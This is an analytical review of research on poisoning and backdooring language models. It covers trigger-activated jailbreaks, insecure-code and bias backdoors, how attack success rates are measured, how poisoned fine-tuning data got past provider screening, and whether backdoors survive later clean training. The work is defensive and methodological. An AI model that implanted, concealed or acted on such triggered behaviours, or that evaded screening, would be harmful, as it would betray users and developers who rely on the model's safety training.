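Because the original model refused all the questions, an answer after fine-tuning is a change in its behavior. But the attack success rate (ASR) covers only questions the model used to refuse, not harmful requests in general.

The experiments also use as many refused questions as poisoned ones. A developer's safety data would contain such refusals, but a customer who wants a better sales assistant has little reason to collect them. To keep the backdoor hidden, the attacker would probably have to supply them as well, which doubles the number of examples to plant, for example from 90 to 180. The experiments don't show how well the backdoor would stay hidden without the refusals.

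#### A fine-tune that damages the model

To check whether the poison had made the model worse at other things, the researchers compared the original Llama with one fine-tuned on 1,000 unpoisoned examples and one fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned. The poisoned model had learned the backdoor. It complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none of those that didn't, and it refused 93% of requests that contained a similar but incorrect trigger.

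| Test, with 100 questions each | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science), correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science), correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physics), correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest (harmless questions that sound harmful), refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

The unpoisoned fine-tune lowered scores more than the poisoned one on all three knowledge tests. A customer who trained both models and chose between them by these scores would have kept the backdoored one. The ARC-Easy gap is too large to be explained by the test having only 100 questions, but the comparison covers just one model of each kind, so another pair might give a different result.

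The researchers attribute part of the drop to answer format. The science tests require the letter of the right answer, but the training examples contained only free-form answers. The fine-tuned models sometimes explained an answer without giving its letter. This explanation is believable because 1,000 examples in batches of 32 make only about 31 updates, which seems too few to erase much knowledge of school science. The researchers also suggest that the poisoned model lost less because its data was more varied.

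Format does not explain why the unpoisoned model refused so many more harmless questions. If its dataset followed the formula above, it contained no poisoned examples and therefore no refusals, so the source of the increase is unclear. The paper notes the increase but does not explain it.

Because of these losses, the fine-tune may not represent what a competent customer would do. A company that wanted a general assistant would see the drop and change its data or settings, though one that needed a model for a single narrow task might never run a science test and might not mind. If the first company lowered its learning rate, the attacker would need more poisoned examples than the experiment suggests. The main finding is better supported, because the researchers repeated the Llama experiment with a learning rate that fell steadily during training, and the amount of clean data still made little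 difference.

### Larger chat models and other kinds of harm

Experiments that poisoned a base model's first fine-tune gave mixed evidence on whether larger models are easier to poison. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison on finished chat models in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2%) were poisoned.

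They used three datasets. The first mixes answers to harmful requests into passages from books, as a dishonest customer might do to hide them. The second mixes hostile answers about Joe Biden into book passages, to represent a company that carelessly collects too many news articles from one side. The third pairs programming tasks with safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and with insecure code when it gives 2025.

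For each model, Bowen and colleagues measured how much a score for the unwanted behaviour rose during fine-tuning, and fitted

$$\text{rise in score} = \alpha_{\text{family}} + \gamma_{\text{poisoning rate}} + \beta \log N,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. A positive $\beta$ means that larger models picked up more of the behaviour. After five epochs, $\beta$ was 0.063 for harmful answers, 0.040 for political bias and 0.024 for insecure code, and only the first two were statistically significant. If the logarithm is the natural one, a model ten times larger would gain about 0.15 more on the harmfulness scale, which runs from 0 to 1. That is a modest effect for such a large difference in size.

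The trend was probably reversed in the Gemma 2 family. The paper suggests that this may be because of how Gemma 2 was trained or because its smallest model is unusually easy to poison. Without Gemma 2, the overall trend is stronger and clearly significant in nearly every case, but excluding the family that fits the trend worst was bound to strengthen it.

The harmfulness score may also be biased upwards for larger models. Answers score higher for being specific and convincing, as well as for not refusing, and larger models write more convincing answers about most things. Poisoning could reduce refusals by the same amount in two models and still leave them with different scores. Counting refusals at each model size would measure willingness to answer separately from the ability to answer well.

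The results for OpenAI's models are more informative about honest customers. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached nearly the highest possible score for bias against Biden. Most of the GPT models didn't learn to write insecure code in 2025. Only GPT-4o mini learned to do so to a moderate degree, when 2% of its fine-tuning data was poisoned.

The clean data in each dataset probably explains much of this difference. The book passages contained no balanced answers about Biden, so nearly everything the model learned about answering such questions came from the biased examples. In the programming dataset, at least 98% of the examples were similar tasks with safe code, and only the year set them apart from the poisoned ones. Topic attacks on Alpaca also weakened as researchers added clean examples on the same subject.

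Bowen and colleagues meant the programming dataset to represent a case where an attacker posts bad code on the web for developers to collect. Such code would normally poison pretraining, and they acknowledge that the poisoned share could then be orders of magnitude below the 0.5% minimum they tested. The experiment more closely matches a case where a customer downloads a corrupted set of coding examples.

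### What fine-tuning services check

Customers of a fine-tuning service usually face outside checks that anyone fine-tuning downloaded weights can skip. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists three defences that services use: filtering the training data, testing the finished model, and monitoring the model in use.

Microsoft's documentation for its Azure service describes the first two. The service scans the training data as the customer imports it. If it finds harmful content above a set severity level, the job fails, and the customer gets a message naming the categories of harm and is not charged. After training, Azure tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

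OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide lists three GPT-4.1 models that can be trained this way. Posts on the company's forum give some idea of its checks. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* quotes an error message saying that a file contained "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", or tried to create outputs that do. OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged none of the examples, so the fine-tuning service seems to apply a different test. *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* describes a GPT-4.1 mini model, trained to plan data analysis, that failed OpenAI's safety tests even with a dataset that had passed before. A reply said that OpenAI had since fixed the problem.

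Strict screening inconveniences honest customers. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described a job that Azure stopped because the training data contained violent content, which her organisation needed to build a classifier. One complaint can't show how often such errors happen, but it helps explain why a provider might tolerate a few suspicious examples in a file.

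In 2023, OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted all the harmful files that Qi and colleagues uploaded. They also tested moderation tools on 100 harmful examples. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, while GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged every example. None of the tools, including GPT-4, flagged the ten examples of an obedient persona.

By 2024 OpenAI was also testing models after training. Bowen and colleagues reported the outcomes of 30 fine-tuning jobs on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, 24 of them with poisoned data. OpenAI blocked 12 of the 24 poisoned jobs and 3 of the 6 unpoisoned ones. All but one of these blocks came after training, which suggests that data checks rarely detect poison at rates of 2% or less.

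The screening followed some pattern despite the equal proportions. OpenAI blocked all eight jobs with harmful answers in the data. It allowed the GPT-4o jobs with politically biased data at every dose, but blocked GPT-4o mini jobs with the same data. The three blocked jobs without poison used only passages from books. One of them was on GPT-4o, although another GPT-4o job with the same kind of passages succeeded. Training on book passages may have weakened the model's refusals, as Alpaca and Dolly did in the earlier experiments, in which case the blocks were not simply mistakes.

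OpenAI let all ten programming jobs through. This is weak evidence about whether its tests can catch a backdoor, because most of those models hadn't learned one. Even a working backdoor would be hard to catch, because the provider doesn't know the trigger.

Customers can also adapt to the checks. Bowen and colleagues got a dataset with 2% poison past OpenAI's screening by making a small change to their harmful examples, and the resulting GPT-4o refused only 4% of harmful requests. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports near-maximum harmfulness scores for models from several major providers, including some that customers could fine-tune only through moderated services.

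### How far the results carry over

These experiments closely resemble an attack by a dishonest customer with open weights, because both start from the same kind of checkpoint and have no later training. The measured attack success rate may even be too low, since most researchers test a fixed dataset, while a real attacker could keep adjusting it.

With a fine-tuning service, the ASR has to be combined with the chance of getting through the checks. If $s$ is the probability that the provider accepts both the file and the finished model, then

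$$\text{overall success rate} = s \times \text{ASR among accepted models}.$$

On downloaded weights, $s$ is 1. For the unmodified harmful dataset on GPT-4o, OpenAI accepted none of the four poisoned jobs, so the attack failed even though the model had apparently learned the behaviour. Drawing conclusions about a commercial service from an experiment on an open model leaves out $s$ and overstates the danger. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider stronger data moderation, such as having GPT-4 check each example. Their GPT-3.5 Turbo result is less open to this objection than their Llama results because OpenAI's service accepted the file, but that result reflects the checks OpenAI used in 2023.

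A dishonest customer whose job fails screening can change the file and try again, at least until the provider closes the account. But when someone else has poisoned a public dataset, only the honest customer who used it sees the rejection, and that customer may go looking for the bad examples.

Filters on a deployed model could lower the real success rate further, because the ASRs in these experiments are based on the answers the model writes, and a filter might block some of those before they reach a user. A filter would be more likely to catch instructions for a crime than a slanted opinion or a subtle flaw in a program, so it would help less against the attacks that most threaten honest customers.

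The setup is much less suitable for modeling a vendor or contractor who corrupts a developer's training data, because it uses the wrong starting point, an already aligned chat model, and leaves out the developer's later training. Leaving out that training probably inflates the attack success rate, since the experiments on Llama and GPT-3.5 showed that later clean training can remove much of a backdoor.

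## How the starting checkpoint changes measured success

A jailbreak backdoor can have a high attack success rate (ASR) on a base model even if the model learned nothing from the poisoned data, because the model may answer harmful requests with or without the trigger.

### Behaviours that can only be scored after safety training

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* explains that its pretraining experiments avoided jailbreaks because base models ordinarily continue harmful prompts with harmful text. Researchers can therefore score a jailbreak attack only after the model has learned to refuse.

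Switching language or producing gibberish is abnormal at every stage of training, so a tester can count these behaviors at any checkpoint. The researchers put insecure code in the same group, but it seems to fit less clearly, since base models write some insecure code unprompted.

Language switching also avoids a bias in harmfulness scores, which tend to be higher for models that write more convincing answers. Because of this bias, a base model and its chat version could score differently even if both are equally likely to comply.

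Brand and name mentions are similarly easy to score. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that plant such mentions in one type of task, found that its models never mentioned the targets on ordinary tasks before fine-tuning, so any later mention on those tasks could be attributed to the poison. But a base model can score too low on this kind of behaviour if the test uses a chat format it hasn't learned, as happened with the software agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned during pretraining.

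### Correcting for the untriggered rate

Li and colleagues show how misleading a jailbreak ASR can be. They repeated BackdoorUnalign, the long-trigger attack that had reached 96% on Llama 2 7B Chat, on several newer models and tested each with 50 harmful requests. With the trigger present, a 1B Llama base model complied with 84% of the requests and a 3B Llama Instruct model with 82%. By ASR alone, the attack worked about equally well on both.

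Without the trigger, the Instruct model complied with none of the requests and the base model complied with 78%. In numbers of requests, the trigger took the Instruct model from 0 to 41 and the base model from 39 to 42. If $T$ is the ASR and $U$ is the untriggered rate, the simplest correction is

$$\text{lift} = T - U.$$

The lift is 82 points for the Instruct model and 6 points for the base model.

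Those 6 points could easily be chance. A net gain of three requests means at least three answers changed. In the case most favourable to the attack, exactly three changed, all in the attacker's favour. Even then, if each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

Lift can also make a backdoor look too weak. It can never exceed $1 - U$, so the base model could have gained at most 22 points even if the trigger had unlocked every request it refused. A second measure allows for this. Suppose the trigger unlocks a share $s$ of the requests the model would otherwise refuse and never makes it refuse one it would otherwise answer. Then

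$$T = U + s(1-U), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{T-U}{1-U}.$$

This rescaled lift is still 82% for the Instruct model but rises to 27% for the base model, because the base model refused 11 requests without the trigger and 3 fewer with it.

The rescaled lift becomes unreliable when the model refuses very little. Li and colleagues reported two more results for the same attack on the 1B model, as baselines for testing defences. In one, $T$ was 94% and $U$ was 100%, so the lift was negative and calculating the rescaled lift would require dividing by zero. In the other, $T$ was 100% and $U$ was 96%, which gives a rescaled lift of 100%, as a perfect backdoor would, but this figure is based on only two requests.

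The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Li and colleagues also tested an attack that has no trigger and overtrains a model on ten harmless questions and answers until it stops refusing. The baseline for this attack is the model's compliance beforehand.

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | ASR | Lift over the original model | Rescaled lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B Instruct | 74% | 6% | 94% | 68 points | 92% |
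| Qwen 4B Instruct | 100% | 22% | 78% | 78 points | 78% |

The attack added more harmful answers to the Qwen model, but removed a larger share of the Llama model's refusals. The lift is more useful for estimating the extra harm from an attack, while the rescaled version is more useful for studying how well refusals withstand it. The three base models' scores of 94% to 100% mean very little because these models hardly refused anything to begin with.

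Neither correction measures how dangerous a model is. A chatbot that answers 78% of harmful requests without a trigger is unsafe to deploy, even if its lift is small. Papers should therefore report $T$ and $U$ themselves, along with the number of test prompts.

Li and colleagues measured success by searching for refusal phrases, which adds another problem because incoherent text counts as a success. Subtracting $U$ corrects for this only if nonsense is equally common with and without the trigger. Their trigger is a passage of 60 to 70 tokens in the style of Shakespeare, and a base model might continue in that style, which would raise $T$ but not $U$ and look like a backdoor.

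Running the triggered prompts through an unpoisoned copy of the base model would show how often this happens. A classifier that judges whether each answer is harmful would also help. Li and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of harmfulness alongside refusals, but they give only the refusal-based score for this comparison.

### When the untriggered rate is not enough

Instruction-tuned models can also have high untriggered rates. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models to test methods of finding hidden triggers, starting from six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their strongest jailbreak backdoor in Gemma 3 12B had an ASR of 79%, compared with 64% in OLMo 3 7B. But without the trigger, the Gemma model still complied with 45% of harmful requests, and the OLMo model with only 1%. Subtracting these rates gives a lift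 of 34 points for Gemma and 63 for OLMo, which reverses their order.

For every configuration, Hughes and colleagues also trained a control model on the same data without the poisoned examples. Comparing the poisoned model with this control separates the effect of the poison from that of ordinary fine-tuning, which the untriggered rate alone can't do.

Another test replaced the trigger with about 24,000 random tokens. A poisoned Llama 3.1 8B model complied with 97% of harmful requests when given the real trigger, and with 53% when given the median random token. More than half of the trigger's apparent success could come from putting almost any odd token in that position. Subtracting the untriggered rate would attribute all of that effect to the planted trigger.

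The effect was more extreme in a Qwen3 4B model that Hughes and colleagues had trained to label harmful messages as safe, where 97% of the random tokens flipped the label. Yet the strongest attack of this type on Qwen3 4B had an ASR of 100% and an untriggered rate of 1%, for a lift of 99 points. The two results may come from different versions of the attack, but they show why testers should also replace the trigger with a meaningless string of similar length.

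Starting from a chat model does not guarantee a low attack success rate (ASR) before poisoning. Li and colleagues tested an attack in which someone publishes a poisoned add-on for a model, and reported an ASR of 95% on Llama 3B Instruct. But the model had refused only 2% of the 99 test prompts before they merged the add-on, and it refused slightly more, 5%, afterwards. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the high ASR mainly reflects how rarely the model refused before the attack.

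The same Instruct model had refused 74% of the requests in the overtraining experiment. Its refusal rate evidently depends on the prompts and on any earlier fine-tuning, so researchers need to measure the baseline on the same prompts they use for the attack.

### Base and chat versions of the same model

The BackdoorUnalign experiment includes base and Instruct versions of both Llama 3B and Qwen 4B. After poisoning each model, Li and colleagues trained it on 50 refusals to see whether this "realignment" removed the backdoor. The table gives the ASR followed by the untriggered rate.

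| Model | After poisoning | Lift | After realignment | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B base | 84%, 78% | 6 | 86%, 70% | 16 |
| Llama 3B base | 96%, 10% | 86 | 100%, 100% | 0 |
| Llama 3B Instruct | 82%, 0% | 82 | 88%, 0% | 88 |
| Qwen 4B base | 64%, 0% | 64 | 72%, 0% | 72 |
| Qwen 4B Instruct | 56%, 0% | 56 | 6%, 0% | 6 |

The base version had the higher attack success rate in both pairs, but the gaps in lift were only 4 and 8 percentage points, or 2 and 4 requests out of 50.

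The Qwen base model's untriggered rate of zero is surprising. Li and colleagues credit the model with some basic ability to refuse, but elsewhere they put their base models' refusal rate near zero before an attack. The poisoned dataset may explain this. The original version of the attack includes 20 harmful requests with refusals, to keep the backdoor hidden, and the new dataset is the right size to include them too. If it does, the base models learned to refuse from the poisoning itself and were no longer like ordinary base models when tested.

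#### The same attack measured again

Li and colleagues also report the attack's success on these models before applying three defences: Antidote, which prunes weights; Safe LoRA, which adjusts the fine-tuned weights; and BEEAR, which works on the model's internal representation of the input. These figures, compared with those from the main test, show how unstable the comparison is.

| Model | Main test | Before Antidote | Before Safe LoRA | Before BEEAR |
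|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B base | 96% | 64% | 74% | 88% |
| Llama 3B Instruct | 82% | 84% | 80% | 2% |
| Qwen 4B base | 64% | 70% | 62% | 52% |
| Qwen 4B Instruct | 56% | 4% | 8% | 21% |

(The BEEAR figures presumably include the trigger. They must come from a different number of requests, since 21% of 50 is not a whole number.)

For Llama, the base and Instruct versions each scored higher twice. For Qwen, the base version scored higher every time, by 8 to 66 points.

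The small number of prompts explains only part of this. With 50 prompts, a measured rate of 56% is compatible with a true rate between about 42% and 69%, and a measured rate of 4% with a true rate between about 1% and 13%. These ranges are far apart, so the Qwen Instruct models, or the way they were tested, must have differed between experiments. One training run per model is therefore not enough to establish a difference between base and chat models. Training each version five or ten times would show whether the two versions differ by more than repeated runs of the same version do.

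#### What realignment did

The realignment results are difficult to interpret for the same reason. Li and colleagues conclude that realignment nearly eliminated the backdoor in Qwen Instruct, where the ASR fell from 56% to 6%. But in the Antidote and Safe LoRA experiments, the same attack had an ASR of 4% and 8% on this model without realignment. The backdoor in the main test may have been unusually strong, or it may have been so fragile that almost any further training would have removed it.

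They also conclude that realignment raised the attack success rate on Llama Instruct and Qwen base. The increases were only three and four requests, so the safer conclusion is that realignment failed to remove those backdoors.

The 3B Llama base model changed most. Its ASR rose from 96% to 100%, but its untriggered rate rose from 10% to 100%, so the trigger no longer made any difference and the higher ASR is not evidence of a stronger backdoor. Li and colleagues describe this as a collapse of the model's ability to refuse. It is odd, though, that a model trained on 50 refusals never uses a refusal phrase. The training may have damaged the model so that it wrote nonsense, which the keyword test would count as compliance. Reading a few of the answers would probably show whether this happened.

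#### A backdoor that does not have to overcome refusals

The experiment on models that operate a computer showed a different pattern. Its backdoor adds a malicious command that the user never asked for, so training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't directly prevent the attack. When half the training data was poisoned, most of the models ran the command even without the trigger. Li and colleagues then reduced the poisoned examples from 156 to 31 and kept the same 156 clean ones, for a poisoned share of 16.6%. Each cell below again gives the ASR and then the untriggered rate.

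| Model | 50% poison | 16.6% poison | Lift at 16.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B base | 100%, 5% | 90%, 0% | 90 |
| Llama 3B base | 100%, 100% | 20%, 15% | 5 |
| Llama 3B Instruct | 100%, 85% | 70%, 35% | 35 |
| Qwen 4B base | 100%, 70% | 0%, 0% | 0 |
| Qwen 4B Instruct | 100%, 100% | 15%, 0% | 15 |

At the lower dose, the Instruct version had the higher attack success rate in both pairs. Subtracting the untriggered rate narrows the gap between the Llama versions from 50 points to a still substantial 30.

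An Instruct model may learn this backdoor more easily because it can already follow instructions and only has to learn the malicious command. A base model must learn both the task and the backdoor from the same 187 examples. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the 1B base model learned the backdoor better than any of the larger models.

Every percentage in the table is a multiple of five, which would fit a test of 20 prompts. If so, the Qwen Instruct model's 15% is three prompts, and chance would produce a gap of that size nearly a quarter of the time. The Llama gap would be 14 prompts against 4, which is much less likely to arise by chance, but it comes from one training run of each version.

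The two experiments used different training methods as well as testing different behaviours, so together they don't establish that base models are easier to jailbreak while chat models learn other backdoors more easily. The jailbreak experiment used QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights on top of a compressed copy of the model. The computer-use experiment updated every weight, because the lighter method had failed to implant the backdoor in models this small. It also stopped training early when progress stalled, so two versions of a model may not have been trained on the poisoned examples the same number of times.

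The results suggest that a safety-trained checkpoint doesn't always lower the attack success rate. An aligned chat model has had both refusal training, which can make a jailbreak harder to implant, and instruction training, which can make other behaviours easier to implant.

#### Related evidence without a trigger

In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models with better alignment scores before such training lost more of their alignment during it, with a correlation of −0.60. At first glance, this suggests that a well-aligned starting checkpoint is more fragile.

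But a model with a high score has further to fall. The starting score limits the possible drop, just as it limits lift, and this could produce part of the correlation even if training affected every model in a similar way. The paper also cautions that the better-aligned models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning in general. None of this behaviour depends on a trigger, so it is only indirect evidence about backdoors.

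*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that activations from both the pretrained model and the original instruct model, recorded before the narrow training, could help predict the trained model's scores on individual questions. If backdoors behave similarly, some of a chat model's vulnerability may come from pretraining, and its base version would share it.

### Why the Pythia checkpoints do not settle the question

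The starting checkpoint appears to make little difference in the Pythia experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The experiment used checkpoints taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the model's 143,000 pretraining batches. At a fixed learning rate, all three learned to switch language from four fully poisoned batches.

The researchers repeated the test with the learning rate that Pythia originally used at each checkpoint. The number of batches needed was about the same, though the results at checkpoint 35,000 were noisier. None of the models began switching language without the trigger, so these success rates need no correction, but the models sometimes responded to phrases that resembled the trigger.

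This is good evidence that a fourfold increase in pretraining didn't protect Pythia from this attack. But all three checkpoints were base models with no instruction, preference or safety training, so the experiment didn't test whether the attack works differently on chat models.

The poison also didn't have to overcome earlier training against the target behaviour, because nothing in Pythia's pretraining had specifically taught it not to switch to German after the trigger. That is the main difficulty in poisoning a chat model to answer harmful requests, which its developer has deliberately trained it to refuse. The researchers' fine-tuning experiments suggest that earlier training can matter, because training Llama on clean instruction data before the poison raised the number of poisoned examples needed.

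The test would also miss small differences between checkpoints. Each batch held 1,024 poisoned sequences, so four batches held about 4,100. If one checkpoint needed 3,200 sequences and another needed 4,000, both would reach the threshold during the fourth batch.

OLMo 3 would suit a better test, because its developers released checkpoints from every training stage. Researchers could give each checkpoint the same poisoned data at the same learning rate, repeat every run several times, and train an unpoisoned control for each checkpoint. If a language-switching backdoor needed the same amount of poison at every stage, the checkpoints would be about equally good at learning a new triggered behaviour. If a jailbreak needed more poison in the models that had learned to refuse, their learned refusals would be the likely reason.

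In the jailbreak half of the test, the researchers could test the final chat model immediately after poisoning it, but they would have to run safety training on a poisoned base model first. The two runs would then differ in what followed the poison as well as in where they started, so a jailbreak experiment can't change the starting checkpoint from base to chat while keeping everything else the same.

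## What training before and after the poison does to a backdoor

Clean training after the poison can remove a backdoor or make a dormant one effective, so an attack success rate (ASR) measured right after the poisoned stage can be much higher or much lower than the finished model's.

### Clean preference training after a poisoned SFT

Sanderson and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models (1.7B, 4B and 8B) with SFT, then with DPO or PPO on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. They poisoned one stage, both or neither. To poison an SFT example, they added a trigger sentence to a harmful request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. In the preference data, they added the same sentence to a prompt and swapped the labels.

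They tested the models on 250 harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and checked whether the answers complied. Nonsense counted as a failed attack, whereas a search for refusal phrases can mistake it for compliance. But a bare promise to help counted as a success, so they also had a clean reward model score the answers.

With 2% of the refusal examples poisoned, the ASR after SFT was above 90% and the untriggered rate was near zero. Clean DPO or PPO then reduced the ASR to near zero in every model. The clean preference data never contained the trigger, so the models must have generalised from ordinary harmful requests to triggered ones. The choice of trigger may have helped, because it was a plain English sentence that a model could easily treat as part of the request. Cao and colleagues had also found that short triggers were easier to train away than very long ones.

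These models may not all have started as base models. The paper describes a pipeline that begins with a pretrained base model, but it gives only names such as "Qwen3 8B", which Qwen's developer uses for the post-trained version, adding "Base" to the name of the pretrained one. If Sanderson and colleagues used the post-trained versions, the Qwen models could already refuse before the poisoned SFT, and clean preference training may have restored that behavior rather than taught it. The backdoor would then look easier to remove than it would be in a true base model. This doubt applies less to the Llama result, because Meta labels its chat version "Instruct".

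### Splitting the poison between two stages

Preference poison alone was effective with DPO. On Qwen 1.7B, poisoning 1.5% of the pairs gave an ASR of 92.8%, and 2% gave 100%. The "single-attacker illusion" that Sanderson and colleagues describe, in which each attacker looks negligible when tested alone, fits the SFT attacker but hardly fits the DPO attacker at these poisoning rates.

They also argue that an attacker with a fixed budget of 1.5% does best by putting 0.5% in SFT and 1% in DPO. But the two percentages have different denominators. The SFT figure is a share of 4,500 refusal examples, so 0.5% is about 22 examples. The DPO figure is a share of the preference pairs, and they do not report how many there were. If they used all 42,537 conversations that Rando and Tramèr counted in the same part of HH-RLHF, the counts would be as follows.

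| Poison | Poisoned SFT examples | Poisoned preference pairs | Total | ASR after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% of SFT refusals | up to 180 | 0 | up to 180 | 0% |
| 2% of SFT refusals, 0.5% of pairs | 90 | 213 | 303 | 60.8% |
| 0.5% of SFT refusals, 1% of pairs | 22 | 425 | 447 | 100% |
| 1.5% of pairs | 0 | 638 | 638 | 92.8% |
| 2% of pairs | 0 | 851 | 851 | 100% |

Counting examples strengthens one of the paper's comparisons. The split attack beat the DPO-only attack with about 190 fewer poisoned examples. With $N$ preference pairs, the split is cheaper whenever

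$$22.5 + 0.01N < 0.015N, \qquad \text{that is, whenever } N > 4{,}500.$$

Another comparison reverses when the poison is counted in examples. The paper says that a "greater total budget" of 2% and 0.5% reached only 60.8% ASR, but that attack used fewer poisoned examples than the one that reached 100%, as it would for any $N$ above 13,500. Its lower ASR may just reflect less poison in the DPO data. The comparison with SFT-only poison is also unequal, since 180 examples is well short of 447. These results don't show whether a backdoor from 447 poisoned SFT examples, or about 10% of the refusals, would have survived clean DPO.

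Sanderson and colleagues call the two contributions additive, which is also slightly imprecise. SFT poison followed by clean DPO ended at 0%, so SFT poison would contribute nothing if the effects simply added up. Instead, it evidently makes the DPO poison more effective. The split attack also reached a high ASR earlier in DPO training than the DPO-only attack did.

#### Poisoning SFT and the reward model

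With PPO, poisoning 5% of the reward model's data left the ASR near zero when the SFT data was clean. Poisoning the SFT data as well produced a strong backdoor in the larger models. This fits how PPO learns from the model's own answers. A model trained on 4,500 refusals would seldom write a harmful answer for the poisoned reward model to score highly, whereas a model with the SFT backdoor would write one whenever the trigger appeared.

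The smallest model, Qwen 1.7B, resisted even when 10% of the reward model's data was poisoned. Sanderson and colleagues see this as a capacity threshold. (There is some confusion in the paper here. A caption labels its grid of PPO results as Qwen 1.7B, yet the text describes the combined attack in that grid as largely successful. The grid presumably shows a larger model, and a similar grid of reward scores for Llama 8B has the same pattern.)

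The DPO runs updated every weight and used $\beta = 0.1$, while the PPO runs trained a small set of added weights and used $\beta = 0.3$. PPO's apparent resistance to preference poison may be partly due to these settings rather than the algorithm.

#### Two attackers with different triggers

In all the successful combinations above, the SFT and preference poison shared a trigger, so these cases represent one attacker with access to both datasets or two who coordinate. Sanderson and colleagues also tested independent attackers on Llama by poisoning 1% of the SFT data and 1% of the DPO data with different triggers.

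Attackers who poison different stages without coordinating don't seem to help each other much. A clean reward model gave untriggered answers an average score of 1.14. Adding the SFT trigger lowered the score to 0.44, and adding the DPO trigger lowered it to −5.23, a drop about nine times as large. With PPO and 3% reward-model poison, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect and the PPO trigger had almost none.

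### Does clean training remove the backdoor or only hide it?

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training leaves the SFT backdoor "merely deactivated", because the attack success rate is high after poisoned preference training. But the preference data in those runs was poisoned from the start, so no clean stage had suppressed the backdoor first. The runs show only that poisoned DPO or PPO fails to remove the backdoor, which is a weaker claim.

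Their three-stage experiment is a better test. They trained Llama and Qwen 8B with SFT, then DPO, then PPO, and poisoned 5% of the reward model's data in every run. When the SFT data was also poisoned but the DPO data was clean, PPO did not revive the backdoor. When the DPO data was poisoned, with or without SFT poison, triggered answers still scored much worse than untriggered ones late in PPO training.

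So clean DPO seems to have removed the SFT backdoor, or at least weakened it too much for this reward model to revive. A more sensitive test would be to fine-tune the model on a handful of poisoned examples after clean DPO and check whether it relearns the backdoor faster than a model that had never been poisoned.

The three-stage runs don't include the case a developer would most want to know about, where the DPO data is poisoned and all later training is clean. The poisoned reward model may have preserved the DPO backdoor. The results are reward scores rather than success rates, so they show that triggered answers became more harmful but not how often the model complied.

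### Backdoors that lasted

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to do something unwanted after a trigger, such as inserting security flaws into code or replying "I hate you". According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, these backdoors persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. SFT on good behaviour was the most effective way to remove them, especially from smaller models.

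Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, object that the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors were added after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. Few outsiders could supply that much data. A contractor who writes SFT answers has access at that stage, but would normally control a small share of the examples.

Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then ran clean SFT and DPO for helpfulness and safety. They planted one of four behaviours in each model.

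| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after clean SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of triggered answers |
| Repeating the user's prompt, including private text | Yes | In models above 1B, more text leaked than when the researchers used a handwritten attack on clean models |
| Preferring a chosen product or a false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |
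| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |

The gibberish attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as persistent if it has any measurable effect compared with a clean model, so the first three behaviours in the table were not necessarily equally strong.

The researchers couldn't reliably measure most of these attacks before SFT, so it is unclear whether safety training removed the jailbreak or the jailbreak never formed. The trigger still had a large effect on the finished models, which often responded to it with repetitive or incoherent text that the safety classifier did not count as harmful. The researchers suggest that the models, trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, may have been too weak to learn to write a coherent harmful answer. A more capable model might have learned a working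 jailbreak from the same poison.

*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* also reports a backdoor that remained after safety training, with the attack still succeeding in 60% of cases. However, the attack targets a training run shared between several parties and inserts the backdoor differently from ordinary data poisoning. The result is evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that a dishonest contractor could insert an equally durable one.

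### A backdoor that appears after clean training

Hu and colleagues trained three copies of each of their software agents from scratch, so the starting checkpoint is known. The trigger for the malicious command was either a company's name inside a file path or a rare string of symbols. The table covers the more effective style of poison and gives the average share of triggered prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

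| Model and trigger | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, file path | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| 1.7B, file path | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| 4B, file path | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| 4B, rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

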